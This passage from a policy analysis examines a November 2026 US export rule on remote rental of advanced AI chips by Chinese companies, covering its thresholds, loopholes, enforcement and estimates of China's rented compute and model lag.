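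Two provisions extend the rule abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so BIS claims jurisdiction over them through a foreign direct product rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope when it deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also switched off an exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content, so a server maker in another country can't escape the control by building the chips into a larger machine.

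BIS will review applications case by case. As written, this is more lenient than its policy on selling China the most powerful chips, such as Blackwell, for which it normally refuses a license. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want rentals and purchases treated alike, but the rule doesn't quite do that.

### How much a Chinese company can still rent

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so an operator can rent at most 757 H100s to the Shenzhen company without a license.

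Running day and night for 90 days, 757 chips provide about 1.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which took about two months on 2,048 H800s. H800s calculate about as fast as H100s, so the Shenzhen company could match that training run in about five months without anyone needing a license.

DeepSeek's figure leaves out the company's earlier experiments, so developing a model like V3 from scratch would take longer than five months. But training methods have improved since 2024, and a company today should need fewer chip-hours for a model of the same quality. The threshold slows the training of a good model on rented chips but doesn't prevent it.

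The rule is a much bigger obstacle to the largest training runs. At 1,000 trillion operations a second each, 757 chips would need more than four years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's old threshold of 10^26 operations. A real training run would take even longer, because chips in practice fall well short of full speed.

The rentals that worried Congress were also far above the threshold. A Blackwell chip in the kind of rack that Indosat bought has a TPP of about 40,000, so the 2,300 chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta total about 92 million, more than seven times the threshold. If the roughly 2,400 chips in Malaysia were H100s, they totaled about 38 million, roughly three times the threshold.

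| Rental | Approximate TPP | License needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 11,985,000 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 H800s, if rented | 32 million | Yes |
| 2,400 chips in Malaysia, if H100s | 38 million | Yes |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | 92 million | Yes |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A company could rent 757 H100s for five years without a license but would need one to rent 1,000 for a weekend. A limit on chip-hours would track the amount of training better. But an operator can apply the current threshold on the day it signs a contract, without predicting how long the customer will stay.

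BIS is less clear about how to count several customers. In explaining the rule, it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". The difference matters to an operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants renting 400 H100s each, because they exceed the threshold only if counted together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider using separate computing power for customers from the listed places, and suggests that industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

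### Splitting a rental between sites

The easiest way around a limit on each data center would be to rent from several, so the rule adds together "linked data centers". These are sites that their operators have networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A cloud company with three connected sites near Kuala Lumpur would probably have to count them as one.

The rule does not appear to add together chips rented at unconnected sites. The Shenzhen company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, each of which would see a customer below the threshold. The company would then have 2,100, slightly more chips than DeepSeek used for V3.

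Three groups of 700 chips are less useful than one group of 2,100 for training a single model, because links between cities are much slower than cables within a building. Researchers have developed methods that need less communication, but they make training more difficult. If the company did connect the three sites for one training run, BIS might argue that they had become linked. But BIS would first have to find out about the connection, and each operator could plausibly say that it didn't know about the others.

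Other work is easier to split. The company could run different experiments at each site, use one site to produce training data, or answer its own customers' questions from all three. These tasks use much of an AI company's computing power, so the gap helps the company more than the difficulty of split training suggests.

### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold can continue for now, but they must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. BIS also gave exporters a conditional 30-day allowance for some chips already in transit.

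Ninety days is long enough to be useful to the customer. A company with 2,048 H100s could use about 4.4 million chip-hours in that time, more than one and a half times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. BIS may have thought this acceptable to avoid making operators break contracts overnight, though Anthropic's users got no such period in June.

The control on data centers doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat. The exemption spares some of China's largest internet companies, which need a lot of computing power to serve customers abroad.

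But a tenant can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and help train a language model at night, and the operator often can't see which it is doing. BIS could ask for a contract that forbids other uses, or for records of how the chips were used. But recommendation systems need training too, so a steady heavy load wouldn't prove that the company was cheating. An honest operator may find this exception harder to apply than the threshold.

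### Licenses for five countries

The control on data centers depends on someone knowing about the Chinese customer. BIS now also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

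Both rentals the Wall Street Journal described were in these countries, and Megaspeed is based in one of them. If Indosat ordered its 32 racks of Blackwell chips today, the seller would have to apply for a license before shipping them. BIS could ask who would use the chips while it could still block the shipment.

Exporters are exempt from this license requirement when they send chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided they file monthly reports. An American cloud company could therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but it would still need a license under section 744.24 to serve a large Chinese customer there. The exemption makes some sense as a security measure, since Washington has more power over American companies, but it also gives them a commercial advantage in countries that are trying to build their own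 cloud industries.

The Shenzhen company may instead rent chips in another country, such as Japan. An operator there can buy chips without a license for the destination, so BIS would have to rely on the operator or its supplier to admit that a Chinese company was renting them. The rule applies equally to Japan and Malaysia, but BIS gets less information before chips arrive in Japan.

The rule also covers companies that might have their own chips made. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and the rule gives the manufacturer fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country subject to a license requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese company that loses access to rented chips to replace them with chips designed through a subsidiary in Singapore.

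### Chips rented in Virginia

The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States. Section 744.24 requires a license for an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it delivers chips to a data center in Virginia, and neither does the data center's owner when it signs up a new tenant. The Shenzhen company needs no license under the rule to rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, although renting 758 in Malaysia would require one.

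The rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, even though the policy is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese AI companies. BIS based the rule on its power over hardware that moves to or within other countries. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, calls cloud access to powerful chips a path of least resistance for companies that can't buy them. If the rule makes data centers in Malaysia harder to use, American ones may become the easier option.

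There are some reasons to worry less about chips rented in Virginia. American courts and investigators can compel a company there to hand over records, and its managers can go to prison in the United States if they break the law. The government could also cut off the tenant quickly once it had legal grounds, and it already has some if the tenant works for a foreign military or intelligence service. A large American cloud company also has government contracts to protect, so it may turn away a suspicious customer without being told to.

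These controls don't help if nobody tells the government about the rental, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities. An ordinary Chinese AI company isn't necessarily working for the military, so an American cloud company may not be breaking any rule by renting it thousands of chips.

Either version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close most of this gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, applying the law would require more identity checks, since an operator can't request a license for a customer it doesn't know is foreign.

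A careful company could still avoid both bills by setting up a subsidiary in California, staffing it with American citizens and having them train the model in Virginia. The House bill would not cover their use of the chips, because neither the subsidiary nor its employees would be foreign persons. The Senate bill would not apply either, because it covers only users outside the United States. With the control on model weights gone, the subsidiary might then be able to send the finished model to Shenzhen without a license. Restoring that control would be a better way to stop this than either bill.

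The defense bill might not help either, because its language on remote access, as Faisal described it, is aimed at overseas data centers.

### What else the Remote Access Security Act would add

Several other gaps in the rule come less from a lack of legal power than from BIS's own choices. BIS set the threshold, the way of adding up sites and the test for who counts as Chinese, and it could change all three by amending the rule. Under the current test, a company with Chinese founders and engineers might avoid the license requirement by moving its headquarters and ultimate parent to Singapore. BIS tells operators to look into Chinese ownership and control, but the requirement itself depends on headquarters.

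| Gap in the November rule | What BIS could do without a new law | What the House bill would add | What the Senate bill would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in Virginia used from Shenzhen | Restrict work for foreign military and intelligence services | Power to require a license | Power to require a license |
| Unconnected sites, each below the threshold | Count a customer's total across sites | Power to license the customer directly | The same, for users from listed countries |
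| Chinese-run company with its parent in Singapore | Change the ownership test | Power over any foreign customer | Little, unless the company or user falls under a listed country |
| Prompts to a hosted model | Very little on a firm legal footing | Probably a power to require a license | Almost certainly nothing |

Even under the bills, no operator would see the total a customer rents across separate sites. BIS could require the Shenzhen company to get one license for everything it rents, but a company that is splitting its rentals to avoid attention is unlikely to apply. Reports from operators would be more useful. If three operators each told BIS about a 700-chip rental, BIS could notice that the customers had the same parent company.

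The November rule does not control what a hosted model can do for its users. Lowering the rule's threshold or improving reporting would not change that, because a person asking a chatbot about a software flaw uses very little computing power.

So the rule weakens the main argument supporters made for the Remote Access Security Act, that it would address chip rentals in Southeast Asia. The stronger argument now is that BIS needs power over chips in the United States. Supporters can also argue that the rule might not survive a lawsuit or a change of policy.

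### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS also made claims in the rule about data centers that had served Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". They matter because an operator or exporter that broke the old rules could face penalties even if it gets a license now.

Wiley Rein reads BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 as having allowed such rentals under the old law. Operators can also cite BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them.

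The 90-day period also suggests that BIS did not think all operators had been breaking the law for years, because otherwise it would have had little reason to offer them time to get a license. It also threatened those who miss the deadline with restrictions on future exports, not with fines for past rentals.

BIS has a better argument about some deals. If an operator bought chips for one Chinese company, gave it exclusive use of them for their whole working life and let it decide how to run them, BIS could say that the Chinese company was the real recipient and the operator was a front. An exporter that knew about the arrangement might then have needed a license under the older controls on Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS would find it much harder to say this about an ordinary cloud company with many tenants.

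The Government Accountability Office found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect after the department stopped enforcing it. The rule would have required licenses for many chips that exporters sent to Southeast Asia after enforcement stopped. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a department that punished companies for relying on its announcement, but exporters can't be sure how BIS will treat those sales. NTD noted that it was unclear how many chips had gone abroad during that year.

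### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

BIS needs staff to enforce the rule. They have to decide on applications from operators with existing Chinese customers, many of which should arrive before the February deadline. They also review orders for five countries with large data center plans and read the monthly reports on shipments to American companies. The hardest job is checking whether a data center abroad serves its declared customers, because BIS officers can't simply walk into a building in Johor and inspect the accounts.

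BIS has a manageable number of companies to watch. Nvidia and AMD design most of the relevant chips, and only large tenants exceed the threshold. It takes about four racks of Blackwell chips to reach it, which would cost about $13 million at the price Indosat paid. A small team that chose its cases well could probably investigate the biggest rentals.

BIS can also stop an operator from buying more chips. A Malaysian court may never enforce an American fine, but a data center that can't buy the next generation of chips will gradually lose its customers. The threat works best on companies that plan to grow. It would do less to an operator that created a new company for one Chinese tenant and expected to close it when the contract ended.

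If BIS has too few staff to process licenses quickly, honest operators will suffer first. A six-month wait for a license is in effect a refusal, and the operator may have to drop an existing customer when the 90 days run out. An operator that never applies loses nothing until it is caught.

Companies also need answers about what the rule means, particularly on linked sites and recommendation systems. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published a week before the rule by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the Commerce Department was concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry. That is a poor combination for a rule with so many new terms. Large cloud companies can pay lawyers to guess what BIS wants, while smaller ones may turn away every Chinese customer or risk breaking the rule. BIS also has to administer the policy of selling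 H200s to China, where the Institute for Security and Technology sees enforcement problems too.

Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The next day, China's commerce ministry warned that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

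The governments of the countries that host the data centers have the most influence over whether the rule works. Malaysia and Indonesia want the investment that data centers bring, whether or not the tenants are Chinese. BIS has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Those threats could persuade a government to take evasion seriously. But BIS also needs that government's permission to inspect data centers, and threatening the country's exports may make permission harder to get.

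## How much a rival loses when access is cut

Even perfect enforcement of the November rule would achieve little if Chinese companies could easily replace what they lost. They would need other chips to replace rented ones, but only a comparable model to replace a hosted one.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has the fullest breakdown for China, with estimates from April 2026 and 90% confidence ranges.

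| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used remotely outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Rentals are the largest source in this estimate, but ChinaTalk calls them "the mother of all uncertainties". It could rely largely on company reports for legal purchases and Chinese production. For rentals, it gave each known foreign cluster a plausible range, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew random values from those ranges. With the other sources at their central estimates, the rented share could be between 25% and 50%.

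A second ChinaTalk article started from how much computing Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after they had finished. Their agreement supports the total more than the rented share, because the second method estimates how much computing China uses, not where the chips are.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure starts from the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, subtracts those bought by China, used by American AI developers or owned by companies with no cloud business, and assumes that Chinese customers could rent all the rest. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end.

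A December estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, points to a similar total. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the group's finding that about 13% of China's remote access runs through data centers in the United States. Most of that is ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. That is about 150,000 H100-equivalents, which would put China's total remote access somewhat above 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This is weak confirmation because the group's range for ByteDance runs from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

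Estimates of smuggling vary too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined an estimate based on chips missing from legitimate supply chains with one based on the number and size of sellers in China's gray market. It describes the result as about a third of China's computing power, excluding rentals. Using Epoch's figure instead of ChinaTalk's lowers the rented share only from 36% to 34%.

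*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that equals about a million H100s. The actual amount of smuggling may therefore be well above Epoch's central estimate.

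Legal purchases have added little lately, although Washington reopened sales of the H200. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since then. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 on this measure, so those purchases equal about 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies use remotely. Nvidia has said the licenses attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

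### What losing the rentals would do

If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and replaced none of them, they would keep 64% of their computing power, on ChinaTalk's central estimate. If their supply doubled every year, recovering the loss would take about eight months. Using ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of rentals, it would take about five months or about a year. The doubling is an assumption, and faster growth would shorten the delay.

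The real loss for training could be larger, because rented chips are often newer than anything Chinese companies can legally buy. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August article in the Chinese business magazine, cites data center staff who say that many Chinese companies train models abroad and run them for customers at home. ChinaTalk doubts that the overseas chips suit large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. But the chips that train a model mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and engineers in China can tolerate a delay of a fraction of a second when they check on progress.

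But some of the rented chips have little to do with building Chinese models. ByteDance, for example, still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, so it may use some American chips to serve that app.

Chinese chipmakers couldn't quickly replace the rented chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Huawei would need two and a half to six and a half years to replace the rented chips, even if it sold nothing to anyone else. Its output should grow, but Epoch AI expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

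Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models what would happen if the United States enforced limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and ended H200 sales. In 2027 the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. That amounts to halving China's supply, but the limits on remote access account for only part of the effect.

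Other figures for the American lead are much larger because they measure something different. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Rhodium's figure also includes the chips Chinese companies already have, which no new control would take away.

Halving a rival's computing power would not make its models half as good. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan also describes designs from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the computing and memory a model uses. Losing rented chips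 might therefore add months to the Chinese lag, but probably not years.

The November rule would also leave some rentals available, since it doesn't cover the American data centers and BIS may license some of the others. But it has already affected the market. Within about two weeks, Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had paused loans for related projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The New York Times counted 85 large data centers in those four countries, at least 29 of them built by companies with Chinese part-owners or customers (Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*).

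### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

How much a user loses when cut off from a hosted American model depends on how good the next best model is. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that American developers have led continuously since 2023. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Open-weight models were closer to the best closed models in early 2026. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January, up slightly from three months in their October 2025 analysis. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the four-month lag is consistent with the seven-month average because that average goes back to 2023.

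In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones. That result was worse than public tests suggest, and a commenter in an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, offered two explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or the American government may have favored American models on tests that only it could run. If DeepSeek did tune its model, that would be a good reason to prefer the center's figure, since real users don't ask questions from public tests.

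By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small difference in scores can still take months to close, and it can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that matter for export controls.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model announced on July 16, probably narrowed the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose the tests, so they may favor its model. Even so, Fable 5 had come out only five weeks before K3 was announced. These measurements are all from July or before, and one strong release from either country can change the gap by months.

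### How much distillation adds

Some of that closeness may come from distillation. The ideal way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train the same model twice, with and without another model's answers. Epoch had to rely on looser comparisons and concluded that distillation might let a developer get similar abilities with several times less computing power.

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from its R1 model. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3% and a smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3%. The gap was wider on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and the smaller model scored 62.1%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Distillation seems to transfer narrow skills to small models much better than it transfers broad knowledge.

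A developer doesn't need an enormous number of answers to distill a model. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in February. But answers alone aren't enough to make a leading model, because the developer also has to let its model practice tasks and learn from its mistakes, which takes more computing.

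Suppose an American developer has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and the Chinese developer cuts the computing power it needs by a factor of three through distillation, which means training its model on the American model's answers. The effective gap falls to about 3.3 times. Losing its rented chips, 36% of its total, would raise the gap to about 5 times, while losing distillation would raise it back to 10.

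That comparison probably overstates the benefit of distillation, which saves computing only when a developer is copying abilities that another model already has. It doesn't help much with running a model for customers or overtaking the model being copied. Epoch itself guesses, with little confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

A ban on access also wouldn't necessarily stop distillation, since Anthropic's terms already barred the developers it accused. A license requirement would add legal penalties, but it wouldn't make false accounts easier to find.

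According to Caijing, the White House official who said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model also said the company had trained its own model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If both claims are right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 depended on American chips and on an American model's answers, and losing either might have delayed it.

### Misuse through hosted and open models

There seems to be no public count comparing misuse through hosted American models with misuse through open-weight ones. There are known cases of both, such as the attacks through Claude Code and the military intelligence tool reportedly built on Llama.

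Counting such cases would be misleading. Anthropic can search its own logs and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps logs of what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private machine. Public records will therefore tend to make hosted models look worse, even if attackers use both kinds equally.

A ban would stop only the attacks that depend on something the newest American models do better, so the number of cases also isn't the best guide to what it would prevent. An attacker who only needs abilities that open-weight models have had for a year can switch to one of them. For the software flaws in Amazon's report on Fable, Anthropic's tests suggest that other models could already do the work.

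### How much time a ban on a model can buy

A ban on foreign use of a hosted model can deny a rival an ability only until someone else offers a model equally good at it. With a four-month lag, a ban can delay the rival by at most about four months if it starts on the day of release, or one month if it starts three months later. The seven-month average lag for Chinese models would raise the limit to seven months, but only for users who couldn't get an open-weight model from anywhere else.

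The June order began three days after Fable 5's launch and lasted 18 days, so it could have delayed a rival by at most 18 days. If the department had kept it in place, the order would have lost most of its value by early October, assuming a typical lag for open-weight models. Lag estimates are averages across many kinds of tests, and a particular American model might keep its lead in hacking for longer, or have no lead.

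This limit applies to each model separately. If the government restricted every new American model as it came out, foreign users would always be about four months behind. That delay could help if defenders used it to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tools. It would help much less if the ban also kept the tools from foreign defenders, as the June order did.

Some of the harm from cutting access is limited for the same reason. A French bank that can get a nearly equal model elsewhere loses little beyond the trouble of switching, though American developers lose the sales whether or not such a model exists.

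Switching to a model such as Kimi K3 costs money, however. Just loading its 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. An intelligence service can afford that, while a small-time criminal would more likely pay someone else to run the model. American chips also help supply these substitutes. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American computing infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform from which to spread.

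### Control of chips and control of access

These differences make the three main controls useful for different purposes.

| | Refusing to sell chips | Cutting off a chip rental | Cutting off a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has | Minutes for the operator, but 90 days for existing customers under the November rule | Hours, as in June 2026 |
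| Reversibility | BIS can approve a later sale but can't recall a delivered chip | The operator can restore access, but the customer keeps any model it trained | The developer can restore access, but the user keeps saved answers |
| Visibility | Sales leave records, but smugglers evade them | The operator sees the customer; BIS often doesn't | The developer sees the prompts but may not know who sent them |
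| Precision | By buyer and type of chip | By customer and size of rental, rarely by purpose | By account and request, but poorly by nationality |
| How long the effect lasts | Potentially years | Until the customer finds other chips | Usually months, until an equal model appears |

Controlling access is the better tool in an emergency. If Anthropic concludes that a customer is attacking hospitals, it can close the account that afternoon and reopen it the next morning if it was mistaken.

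Chip controls work better for slowing the development of new models. A company needs chips for as long as it trains models and serves customers, and alternatives stay scarce for years. This also applies to rented chips, if BIS can find the rentals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Ending those contracts would take away computing power that the customers were counting on.

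The main weakness is that the rentals are hard to find. King's highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, a wider spread than Epoch's for smuggling, even though most rentals have been legal. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. BIS was still mapping the overseas rentals in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

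Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. That is mostly true of what a customer can compute. But Washington and its partners could still cut off access only to the chips outside China, which make up about a million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate.

That may be a reason to let Chinese companies keep renting, so that Washington could cut them off in a crisis, but it would shrink the American lead in computing power. Rhodium Group modeled a policy of this kind, in which American cloud companies handle China's remote access. By 2030 the United States would have five times as much computing power as Chinese firms could use if China's chipmakers struggled, and three times as much if they did well. Under the stricter policy, it would have 17 times and five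 times as much. By keeping the option to cut China off later, the United States would therefore give up most of its potential lead if China's chipmakers struggled, which is when Chinese companies would have the fewest alternatives.
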